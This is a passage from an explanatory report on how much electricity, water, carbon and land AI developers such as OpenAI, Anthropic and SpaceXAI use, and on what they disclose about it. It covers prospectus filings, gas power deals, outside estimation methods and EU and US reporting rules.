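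Leitmotiv's estimate of OpenAI's emissions has appeared in two versions. Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, give 115.78 million metric tons for 2026 to 2030, while Bot Mutiny gives more than 127 million tons. The gap is almost exactly the difference between metric tons and the smaller US ton, which illustrates why the standard units that Aczel and colleagues recommended would be useful.

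### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has disclosed far more about its computing to investors than to the general public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, is dated 26 October. In it, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people "materially affected" by its conduct, who would seem to include people living near a data centre.

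Anthropic's S-1 includes a risk section headed "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". According to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), the filing discloses that some of the company's planned data centres will run on their own on-site gas plants. The gas industry's trade press welcomed the disclosure.

A share prospectus is a poor source of information about a company's environmental footprint, because its risk section exists to warn buyers of what could lose them money. A gas shortage could lose them money, but the carbon dioxide from burning gas need not, unless a regulator, court or customer makes the company pay for it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers those risks at length but has little on the risks to everyone else. That is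 a fair comment on Anthropic's priorities, though the focus on investors also comes from the purpose of a prospectus.

Anthropic had also reportedly agreed in September to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired engines from a Texas company, OnePWR Solutions. *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) calls it the largest known single purchase of its kind by an AI lab. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes it as a way for the company to secure its own power before the share sale. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026), written the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, says the company was relying on gas for its coming data centres but saying little about the climate.

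Guterres asked for renewable power at every data centre by 2030. Some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A 20-year gas contract signed in 2026 would last until 2046, 16 years past Guterres's deadline. Anthropic could leave it early or run the gas engines only as backup, but either way it would pay for equipment it barely used.

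Anthropic's financial figures give a sense of how much computing it rents. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the leases cover years of future payments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

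Spending on rented computing is a poor measure of electricity use, though. The price covers chips, buildings, interest and the provider's profit as well as electricity, and all of these vary between contracts.

SpaceX told its investors even less about the environment. Before its 2026 share sale, it revised its prospectus to name water scarcity as a business risk, Raimonde and Maxwell reported. The prospectus didn't address emissions, and the omission had no visible effect on the sale.

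### Promises about bills and water

When a large data centre connects to the grid, the utility may have to build substations and power lines, and it often charges all its customers for part of the cost. The extra demand can also raise the price of power. In February 2026, Anthropic made commitments in the United States to address both problems. It was probably under pressure, because OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar commitments on costs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and New York senators had just introduced a bill to temporarily halt new data centre permits.

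Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It also promised to bring new power generation online to match their electricity needs and, until that is running, to estimate and cover their effect on electricity prices. OpenAI's Stargate Community commitment, named after its data centre programme, includes minimising water use and protecting local ecosystems.

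The next table sets these promises beside the figures that would let an outsider check them.

| Promise | Company | Figure that would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 100% of grid connection upgrades | Anthropic | cost and megawatts at each site |
| Match electricity needs with new generation | Anthropic | megawatt-hours used and generated, by fuel |
| Cut power use when the grid is under strain | Anthropic | megawatts cut, and for how many hours |
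| Use water-efficient cooling | Anthropic | litres withdrawn and consumed at each site |
| Minimise water use | OpenAI | litres withdrawn and consumed at each site |

The only number in Anthropic's promises is 100 per cent, and it is a share of a cost the company does not state. Amazon's renewable match has the same problem, because it is 100 per cent of a total that Amazon has not disclosed.

The promises still have value for households, whose bills won't include the cost of a new substation if Anthropic pays for it. But a company can keep this promise without moving any closer to what Guterres asked for. Anthropic promised "net-new power generation" and didn't say that it would be renewable or even low-carbon, so the gas engines are consistent with the pledge and may even be the quickest way to honour it.

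"Water-efficient" is just as vague. Among the large cloud companies, on-site water use ranges from 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour at Amazon to roughly 1.1 at Google. A data centre whose computers use 500 GWh a year would use 60 million litres at Amazon's rate and about 550 million at Google's, so a town can't plan its water supply from the description alone.

Anthropic makes its commitments directly where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. A large exception is the capacity it leases in existing data centres, where it is only "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices.

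Anthropic will need most of the missing data anyway to keep these promises. It can't match its electricity use with new generation, or estimate how much it has raised local prices, without knowing how much power each site uses and when. Publishing those figures would take very little extra work, though it might reveal a commercial secret.

### Why the cloud companies' reports don't fill the gap

The emissions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft report already include those from the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but these are difficult to separate from the rest.

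What a company reports depends on whether it controls the equipment. The table shows how companies usually report under the operational control approach, though they have some room to argue about who is in control.

| Arrangement | Owner of the site | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rents a cloud provider's servers, which run on grid power | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Developer runs its own chips in a leased building on grid power | Scope 3 | Scope 2 |
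| Developer rents servers at a site where the owner burns gas for power | Scope 1 | Scope 3 |
| Developer owns and runs gas engines at its own site | not applicable | Scope 1 |

A hypothetical developer whose rented servers use 500 GWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would cause 200,000 tonnes of emissions. The cloud provider would include them in its Scope 2 total of 12 million tonnes, which covers all its customers and its own products. The developer would include them in its Scope 3 total of 350,000 tonnes, along with emissions from office supplies, flights and a share of chip manufacturing.

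A reader with both reports knows that the developer's share of the provider's electricity emissions is below 350,000 tonnes. If the developer publishes only Scopes 1 and 2, that upper limit rises to 12 million tonnes. Neither report includes the 200,000-tonne figure, though both companies may have done their accounts correctly. Adding the two reports together would count the same tonnes twice.

Under market-based accounting, the developer can report zero emissions for the same servers if the provider has bought clean-power certificates for all 500 GWh and passes the benefit on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all claim to match 100 per cent of their electricity with renewables, so a future report from OpenAI or Anthropic could show very low emissions from rented computing even if the companies did not change how they run their models. Publishing the location-based figure, or better still the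 kilowatt-hours, would prevent certificates from hiding the impact of that computing.

The amounts are large even for the biggest providers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes Anthropic's deal with Google as reportedly covering up to a million of Google's chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity. One gigawatt running at 80 per cent for a year uses 7 TWh, about a sixth of Google's electricity use in 2025. When that capacity is running, Google's total will rise substantially, and nobody outside the two companies will know how much of the increase is Anthropic's.

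Financial accounts have the same problem. According to capefearadvisors, Google and Amazon include their computing deals with Anthropic, its two largest, only within larger totals in their filings. SpaceX's prospectus lists a smaller deal with Anthropic separately, at $1.25 billion a month. Investors can't reconstruct the whole picture, even though they have far stronger rights to information than people who live near data centres.

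California's law was supposed to close part of the gap by adding Scope 3 reporting in 2027. In August, Raimonde and Maxwell warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might classify rented computing as Scope 3 and so delay reporting most of their emissions for a year. That delay may now be much longer, because in November a federal appeals court halted enforcement of the Scope 3 requirement while letting Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead, as Mirza (2026) explains in *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*. While enforcement is halted, a developer that rents all its servers could comply by reporting little more than the emissions from its offices.

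Anthropic's emissions report could be more informative if the company owns and runs its gas engines itself. Their emissions would then count as Scope 1, and the court left the requirement to report those in place. If a contractor ran the engines and sold Anthropic the finished computing, the same emissions could fall under Scope 3 and be left out of the mandatory report.

The missing figures also make the developers' customers' emissions accounts less reliable. A company that buys AI services should count the associated emissions in its own Scope 3 total, but *Environmental Impacts of AI Working Group*, from the sustainability consultancy BSR, notes that companies using AI lack information about its energy use and carbon emissions. BSR plans to compare the disclosure practices of major AI providers.

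In the meantime, customers can estimate emissions from what they spend. Ethisphere suggests a factor of 0.1177 kg of CO₂e per £1 spent, so £10,000 a year on Claude or a similar service comes to 1,177 kg. This is better than reporting nothing, but like other estimates based on spending, the figure wouldn't change if Anthropic moved the work from a hydroelectric grid to a gas plant.

### What permits reveal in Memphis

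SpaceXAI runs its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, on gas turbines. The company has not published an emissions inventory, so most public information about the data centres' pollution comes from regulators, lawsuits and reporters.

A data centre that burns gas on site is subject to air-pollution law in a way that one buying grid power is not. In the United States, the operator of a large set of turbines normally needs a permit, and the application has to list the equipment and the most it could emit. These documents are public, so they disclose the size of a company's power plant even when its sustainability report does not.

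The power plant for the Colossus 2 data centre is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It could emit more than 1,700 US tons (about 1,540 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides a year, according to *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice. The group thinks this probably makes the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in greater Memphis. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog, which aggravates asthma and other lung diseases.

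Earthjustice's lawyers are suing the company, so they have a reason to choose the most alarming number. The figure is also for potential emissions, roughly what the plant would emit if it ran all year at the limit of its equipment and permit. Actual emissions could be well below that. Still, the figure covers a named pollutant at a named site, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one like it for any data centre.

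A turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions can't easily be converted into a carbon footprint. Pollution controls can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust without removing carbon dioxide, so two plants with the same carbon emissions may differ tenfold in nitrogen oxides.

The turbines' capacity is a better starting point for estimating emissions. For a national estimate of planned on-site gas plants, including projects backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg assumed they would run at 60 to 100 per cent of capacity (Fortune, 2026). On that assumption, each 100 megawatts of turbines generates 526 to 876 GWh a year. If simple turbines emit about 550 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 290,000 to 480,000 tonnes. A permit that lists the turbines therefore lets anyone estimate annual emissions to within a factor of two.

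Relying on permits for information works only if the company applies for them. Raimonde and Maxwell reported that some of the turbines powering the Memphis-area data centres still lacked clean air permits in August 2026. Those turbines may also be missing from the permit records, which would leave the public with the least information about the equipment that has had the least regulatory scrutiny. The lawsuit therefore matters for disclosure as well as air quality, because a court can order a company to hand over operating records that it has never published. Lexology describes the company as believed to be the first to face court action over a failure to consider the impact of its data centre emissions, so there is little precedent for how much information will become public.

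Air permits also leave out water use, which is much less well documented. *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* (Joshi, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the industry, relays a report that work on a water-recycling plant in Memphis had halted. This account is second-hand and gives no volumes. The utility that supplies the site must know how much water it takes, and SpaceX has warned its shareholders about water scarcity, but residents cannot learn the amount from either fact.

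Permits don't show who is using the computers either. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus, and told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was engaging with community members and city officials, including the mayor. In carbon accounts, the turbines' emissions belong under SpaceX's Scope 1, and Anthropic's share belongs under its own Scope 3, which it may never have to report. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) uses the campaign group's own tracker to rank Anthropic's air pollution above SpaceXAI's. Any such ranking depends on how it treats a site that SpaceX owns and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use. The two companies could resolve this by publishing how much of the site's electricity each of them uses.

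## How do outside researchers estimate what companies leave out?

Outside researchers estimate that AI systems used between 80 and 200 TWh of electricity in 2025. Companies don't publish the figures that would narrow this range, so researchers work from what they can count, such as server shipments, chip production and the cooling equipment outside data centres. They then multiply their electricity estimates by average figures for carbon, water and land. The carbon averages agree fairly well, but the water averages differ almost tenfold.

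### Starting with all the world's data centres

The simplest method starts with an estimate of the electricity that all data centres use and works out AI's share. In November 2025, the market research firm Gartner (2025) projected that data centres would use 448 TWh that year, including 93 TWh for servers designed for AI. Aczel and colleagues used similar figures in the UN University report behind the Initiative. Gartner (2026) later revised its figures to 447 and 95 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a higher total of 485 TWh.

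Nobody has meter readings for all the world's data centres, so these totals come from models. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the main input to its model is the industry's projections of server shipments. If buyers leave many of those servers idle, the estimate will be too high.

AI's share is less certain than the total. Gartner's 95 TWh covers only the AI servers, while ordinary servers used 193 TWh, and cooling and other infrastructure used another 159 TWh. Dividing that 159 TWh in proportion to the servers' electricity use would bring AI to about 147 TWh, or a third of all data-centre electricity. AI servers often run in newer, more efficient buildings, and with a PUE of 1.2 their total would be 114 TWh, or about a quarter. Either way, Aczel and colleagues' figure of about 20 per cent for AI is probably too low, and it also leaves out AI that runs on ordinary servers.

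Google's researchers reported that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021, according to de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*. Google has since stopped publishing the figure and called the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful".

### How the UN University reached 4.5 trillion litres

Aczel and colleagues multiplied 448 TWh by the average carbon, water and land footprints of the world's electricity. Dividing their totals by 448 TWh gives the average footprints they used.

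| Footprint | All data centres, 2025 | Implied factor per kWh | AI's part (93 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 189 million tonnes CO₂e | 0.42 kg | 40 million tonnes |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | about 10 litres | over 900 billion litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | about 150 cm² | 1,400 km² |

The water and land figures cover only electricity generation, not on-site cooling or the land under the buildings. The totals in the second column cover all uses of data centres, including email, banking and video.

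The press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), opens by stating that AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, but that comparison uses the projected footprint of all data centres, 9.3 trillion litres. AI's share is 3.7 trillion litres, enough for about 500 million people at the minimum of 20 litres a day that the researchers assume. Guterres's water comparison uses the same method.

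The next table lists other factors to check these against. de Vries-Gao (2025) collected or calculated most of them in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. The last column applies each water factor to the same 448 TWh.

| Basis of the factor | Carbon per kWh | Water per kWh | Water for 448 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN University, world average | 0.42 kg | about 10 litres | 4.5 trillion litres |
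| IEA, the world's data centres | 0.40 kg | 1.0 litres | 0.5 trillion litres |
| Reports of eight large technology companies | 0.36 kg | not available | not available |
| American data centres of Apple, Google and Meta | 0.36 kg | 3.4 litres | 1.5 trillion litres |
| Meta's own report for 2024 | 0.32 kg | 3.9 litres | 1.8 trillion litres |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US data centres | not given | 4.5 litres | 2.0 trillion litres |
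| Siddik and colleagues, US data centres in 2018 | 0.44 kg | 5.3 litres | 2.4 trillion litres |

The UN University's carbon factor is reasonable. The IEA's 0.40 kg is per kilowatt-hour generated, and some electricity is lost before it reaches a data centre. Dividing the same emissions by the 415 TWh that data centres consumed in 2024 gives 0.44 kg, slightly more than the UN University's factor. For 448 TWh, the plausible range is about 160 to 200 million tonnes, which includes 189 million.

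The UN University's carbon projection for 2030 is weaker because it assumes that power grids will get no cleaner in five years. Aczel and colleagues applied the same emissions factor to 945 TWh and got 399 million tonnes. The IEA expects almost the same electricity use in 2030, but puts data-centre emissions at about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

The water factor is two to ten times higher than the others, partly because of location. The United States has about 45 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and its electricity takes at least 43 per cent less water than the world average. Using the American factor for that share would cut the total by about a fifth. The rest of the gap probably comes from how researchers count evaporation from reservoirs and the water used for bioenergy, which Aczel and colleagues put at more than 30 times the figure for coal.

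The land factor, a world average of 3.8 acres for each gigawatt-hour generated in a year, is harder to test because the companies have published nothing to compare it with. It probably overstates the land used to generate the industry's electricity, because the industry is centred on the United States, where each gigawatt-hour takes only a fraction of the average. In Britain, it takes more than four times the average.

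### Does water behind a dam count?

In *Is the AI water panic real?*, Scrimgeour (2026), a researcher at the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, objects to the whole approach, pointing out that water that turns a dam's turbines flows on downstream, where other people can use it. That is true, but the UN University can't have counted that water. A dam 100 metres high must pass about 4,000 litres through its turbines to generate one kilowatt-hour. Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity, so counting the flow would put the world average above 500 litres per kilowatt-hour, not 10.

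His other argument is stronger. The amount of water available to a dam depends on the rain and snow in its catchment, and closing a data centre would not save any of it for another purpose. Most of the evaporation would also continue, since a reservoir loses water to the sun whether or not anyone buys the power. An average water footprint therefore doesn't show how much water a new data centre takes from other users. It is a better guide for power stations that evaporate water for cooling, because they use more water when they run more. Rising demand for electricity can also lead to new dams.

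Scrimgeour also notes that extra water in a Swedish reservoir does not help a household in sub-Saharan Africa. The UN University's comparison gives a sense of scale, but it can mislead readers into thinking that AI takes water from those households. He estimates that 3.7 trillion litres is a little more than double what California uses to grow almonds.

### Counting chips

De Vries-Gao worked up from the hardware instead of using sector totals. Most advanced AI chips pass through one bottleneck, the process in which Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) joins processors and memory into one package. TSMC couldn't meet demand in 2023 and 2024, so its packaging capacity is a good guide to how many chips it finished. Analysts estimate that capacity in wafers, the round silicon discs that TSMC cuts up, and the size of a chip determines how many fit on each. For example, Nvidia's estimated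 115,059 wafers for its Hopper chips in 2024, at 29 chips each, would have yielded 3.3 million chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024 | wafers × chips per wafer | 5.8 million chips |
| Rated power of those chips | × 400 to 750 watts each | 3.8 GW |
| Chips for other companies, such as Google | ÷ 57% of packaging capacity | 6.7 GW |
| Rest of the server | × 1.79 | 12.0 GW |
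| Typical use, cooling and building overhead | × 65% × 1.2 | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity over a year | × 8,760 hours | 82 TWh |

The third step is the weakest. The other companies' chips account for 43 per cent of the packaging capacity, and their makers had not disclosed the details needed to estimate their power use. De Vries-Gao assumed that these chips use as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. Leaving them out lowers the estimate to 5.3 GW, or 46 TWh. The method also assumes that customers plugged in every chip, and it excludes chips made before 2023.

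TSMC planned to double its capacity again in 2025. If chip production also doubled, AI's power demand would reach 23 GW by the end of that year, almost half the average demand of all data centres in 2024. De Vries-Gao warned that problems with a newer packaging process could slow this growth.

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers differently, by dividing Nvidia's revenue from each type of chip by the chip's estimated price. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips it tracks would draw more than 10 GW, excluding the rest of the server and the building. De Vries-Gao's 23 GW estimate implies about 16 GW for the chips alone. His figure may therefore be too high, though Epoch AI doesn't track every chip.

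### From gigawatts to carbon and water

De Vries-Gao then estimated that AI systems could have a carbon footprint of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2025 and a water footprint of 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. For each kilowatt-hour, he used the IEA's carbon factor of 0.40 kg and a water factor of about 3.8 litres, with 3.4 litres used at power stations and 0.4 litres for on-site cooling.

These ranges come entirely from uncertainty about how much electricity AI used. The low end includes only hardware made by the end of 2024, running throughout 2025. The high end also includes hardware made during 2025 as if it had run all year, which is impossible because companies were still installing it. If demand rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW over the year, AI used about 142 TWh, which would mean 56 million tonnes of CO₂ and 540 billion litres of water. That is a more reasonable central estimate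 for 2025, and the electricity use falls within the 114 to 147 TWh calculated above from Gartner's figures.

The published ranges don't include the uncertainty about where the servers are. Among the American data centres that de Vries-Gao examined, the local grids emit 0.17 to 0.46 kg and consume 0.7 to 12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Using 142 TWh would emit 24 million tonnes if it all came from the lowest-emitting of these grids and 65 million if it all came from the highest-emitting. The water footprint could be from 150 billion to 1.8 trillion litres. The true figures can't be that extreme, because companies spread their AI servers over many grids, but outsiders can't calculate them without knowing the servers' locations.

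In October 2025 de Vries-Gao checked the environmental reporting of eleven companies that buy large numbers of AI systems. ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports, and none of the other nine gave a separate figure for AI on any measure. Google gave water consumption for each data centre but not electricity, so he assumed that every site uses the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour.

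Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, consumed very little water, so that assumption gives an average demand of about 90 kilowatts, far too little for a large data centre. The site more likely uses a cooling system that needs almost no water. The errors seem to cancel out across all the American sites, since he calculated emissions of 7.2 million tonnes and Google reported 6.9 million for North America.

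The two main studies disagree most about water. Aczel and colleagues attribute over 900 billion litres of water to AI's 93 TWh of electricity. De Vries-Gao's highest estimate is lower, at 765 billion litres, even though it is based on more than twice as much electricity and includes water for on-site cooling.

His search for these inputs helps explain the transparency ranking he gave Axios in July, which put Meta first, Google and Microsoft in a "toss-up" for second, and Amazon last. Meta publishes the figures he needs most, which are the electricity use of each site it owns and the water used to generate its electricity. The ranking is one researcher's judgement of transparency, not environmental performance, and he made it before Meta published its 2026 report.

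### Counting fans from space

A large data centre is hard to hide. It gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation close together, then counts the units and their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. Two formulas turn that into electricity:

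power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power for the whole site = power for computing × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the site's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computers. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Each tower had two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Other estimates are less precise, but Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

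Researchers also check their estimates against permits and company statements. Air permits list backup generators, and much of what the public knows about SpaceXAI's turbines near Memphis comes from them. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

These figures are for capacity, not actual use. One Abilene building would use 1.29 TWh a year at full power but 0.84 TWh at 65 per cent, and a satellite photograph can't show which is closer. Water permits also show how much is allowed rather than how much is used. Google's permit for Mesa, Arizona, allows 5.5 billion litres a year, according to Aczel and colleagues, which is more than any American Google site in de Vries-Gao's study consumed in 2023.

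Some sites are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the tenant of a data centre is often a secret. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has a rival model based partly on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that outsiders can't easily compare the two because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

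Developers sometimes disclose their computing capacity, from which researchers can estimate their electricity use. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its capacity had grown from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Running 0.6 GW at 65 per cent of capacity for a year would use about 3.4 TWh. This is about nine times the 383 GWh that Aczel and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT's text prompts, but OpenAI's capacity also has to cover training, images and its other work.

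### Outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI has not published the energy it used to train GPT-4 or GPT-5. For GPT-4, Aczel and colleagues cite outside analyses that estimate 50 to 70 GWh over about 100 days, compared with 1.3 GWh for GPT-3. Aczel and colleagues multiplied the midpoint of that range, 60 GWh, by their world averages. They had no data for GPT-5, so they extended the trend from GPT-3 and GPT-4.

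| Model | Electricity | Carbon | Water for electricity | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 GWh | 25,000 tonnes | 592 million litres | 0.9 km² |
| GPT-5 | about 100 GWh | 42,000 tonnes | 1 billion litres | 1.5 km² |

The GPT-5 row is little more than a guess, because a trend through two models is weak evidence about a third, and developers can train a capable model with far less energy. The same researchers give 2.5 GWh for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, or one twenty-fourth of their figure for GPT-4.

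Even the estimates of GPT-4's footprints depend heavily on the averages used. If OpenAI trained the model in Microsoft's American data centres, the carbon estimate would be about 20,000 tonnes at 0.33 kg per kilowatt-hour, the average for Microsoft's electricity in the year to June 2024. The water estimate would be 270 million litres using the Berkeley laboratory's factor, less than half the UN University's figure.

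*Making AI Less “Thirsty”* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres could evaporate 700,000 litres of water on site. The UN University's factor would give nearly 13 million litres for the same training run, 18 times as much, because it covers the water used to generate the electricity instead of the water evaporated on site.

### When better figures arrived

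Some estimates have been badly wrong. Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, a year of severe drought, according to Aczel and colleagues. That was four to seven times the earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million litres. Local farmers have opposed the site's water use ever since.

An estimate for a data centre in Chile was wrong in the other direction. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that it was using 1,000 times as much water as the local town. Scrimgeour writes that Hao had relied on a government report that confused litres with cubic metres (a cubic metre is 1,000 litres). Anyone with the original figures and their units could have caught the mistake without secret data.

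Epoch AI's model estimated 1.5 GW for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for the building's size. Epoch AI found that its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size.

Meta's disclosure of its indirect water use cast doubt on the IEA's estimate for the whole industry. The IEA's figures for 2023 imply about 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour of data-centre electricity, while Meta reported 3.6 litres for the same year. Meta's sites aren't typical, though. Its data centre in Prineville, Oregon, uses 13 per cent of the electricity at the American sites that de Vries-Gao studied but accounts for 42 per cent of their indirect water. Without Prineville, the average for those sites falls from 3.5 to 2.3 litres, which is still more than double the IEA's figure.

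## What does the law require, and why do companies withhold the rest?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires an AI company to publish how much electricity, water or land its AI uses. The closest rules apply to data centres or whole companies, and regulators keep much of the data they collect confidential. California's SB 253 requires large companies to disclose their emissions publicly, but it doesn't cover electricity use, water or land.

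| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, equipment and data traffic | European database, sometimes through a national one | Aggregated figures | In force since 2024 |
| EU rating scheme | The same operators | PUE, WUE and other indicators | The same database | A label for each data centre | Adopted by the Commission in September, first labels due by 15 August 2027 |
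| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Known or estimated energy consumption of the model | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing | In force |
| California's SB 253 | US companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in California | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | California Air Resources Board | The company's emissions | First reports were due on 10 November, Scope 3 halted |
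| US Form EIA-872 | Data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment | Energy use and site characteristics | Energy Information Administration | National statistics | Proposed on 27 November |
| US permitting bill (BAAJA) | Electricity utilities | Electricity sold to data centres | Energy Information Administration | Possibly a figure for each utility | Passed by Congress on 1 December |

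Confidential reports are still useful. With meter readings from every data centre, a regulator could replace the national totals that researchers now estimate from server shipments, and grid planners could build for actual demand. But residents can't look up confidential filings, so these reports wouldn't address Guterres's complaint that communities are left uninformed.

### Europe's database and its new labels

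The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 sets a low threshold for mandatory reporting, 500 kilowatts. Microsoft's data centres in Boydton, Virginia, draw about 700 times as much on average. Operators must report each calendar year's figures by 15 May of the next year, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre trade association EUDCA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what they must report and determines how much of it becomes public, as Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024) explains.

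The European Commission's online dashboard presents only aggregated data, although the Commission describes this as "mandatory public reporting". The directive requires operators to publish information about each data centre, except anything that the law protects as a trade secret or as confidential. An operator that successfully claims this protection for its electricity use can report the figure to the database without publishing it. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, confidentiality and commercial sensitivity have already caused problems with the reporting.

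The labels would be a real change because the public would see a result for each data centre. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary of the July 2026 draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes grades from A to G for PUE and WUE, like those on refrigerator labels. An A requires a PUE of at most 1.15 and a WUE of at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour. A PUE above 1.90 or a WUE above 1.00 results in a G.

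Based on their worldwide averages, Google, Meta and AWS would all get an A for PUE. For water, AWS would just miss an A, at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, and Google would get a G, at about 1.1. This comparison is rough because the label counts the fresh water a site takes in, while Google reports the water it consumes, and because individual sites will differ from the average.

Both grades are for ratios, and total electricity use isn't among the indicators that Linklaters lists. Microsoft's data centres in Dublin withdraw about 0.01 litres per kilowatt-hour, so they should easily get an A for water. They also use 1.3 TWh of electricity a year, which the label would not show.

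The label gives more information about power contracts. One indicator counts certificates from any connected European market area, regardless of when the power was generated. Another requires new power plants and matches their output to the data centre's use over time. The label lists nuclear power separately from renewables, so a reader who takes Guterres's "renewable" literally can exclude nuclear.

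The technology trade group CCIA objected to the scheme on the day the European Commission adopted it, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). Geography does matter, because cooling a building takes less water and electricity in Ireland than in southern Spain. The Commission's stated aim partly answers the objection, since the scheme should make it easier to compare data centres in the same region, according to the Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

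The European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. That period ended around 21 November unless either of them extended it. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then add some auditing, so the first labels will probably rely on unaudited figures. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, and its consultation on them closes on 14 December 2026.

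### The energy figure in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to models, so it could yield information that a building's electricity meter can't provide. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as the one behind a chatbot, must keep technical documentation that includes the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If the developer doesn't know the energy use, it can estimate it from the computing resources used.

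The developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but doesn't have to publish the energy figure or share it with customers. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt unless the model is capable enough to count as a "systemic risk".

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice adds a standard form on which developers record training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they record the computation used in a benchmark test, not the electricity a service uses in a year.

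OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore have an energy figure on file for each of their newer models, but neither publishes one. This weakens any argument that the figure is too difficult to produce, and publishing it would take much less work than measuring it.

### California's first reports

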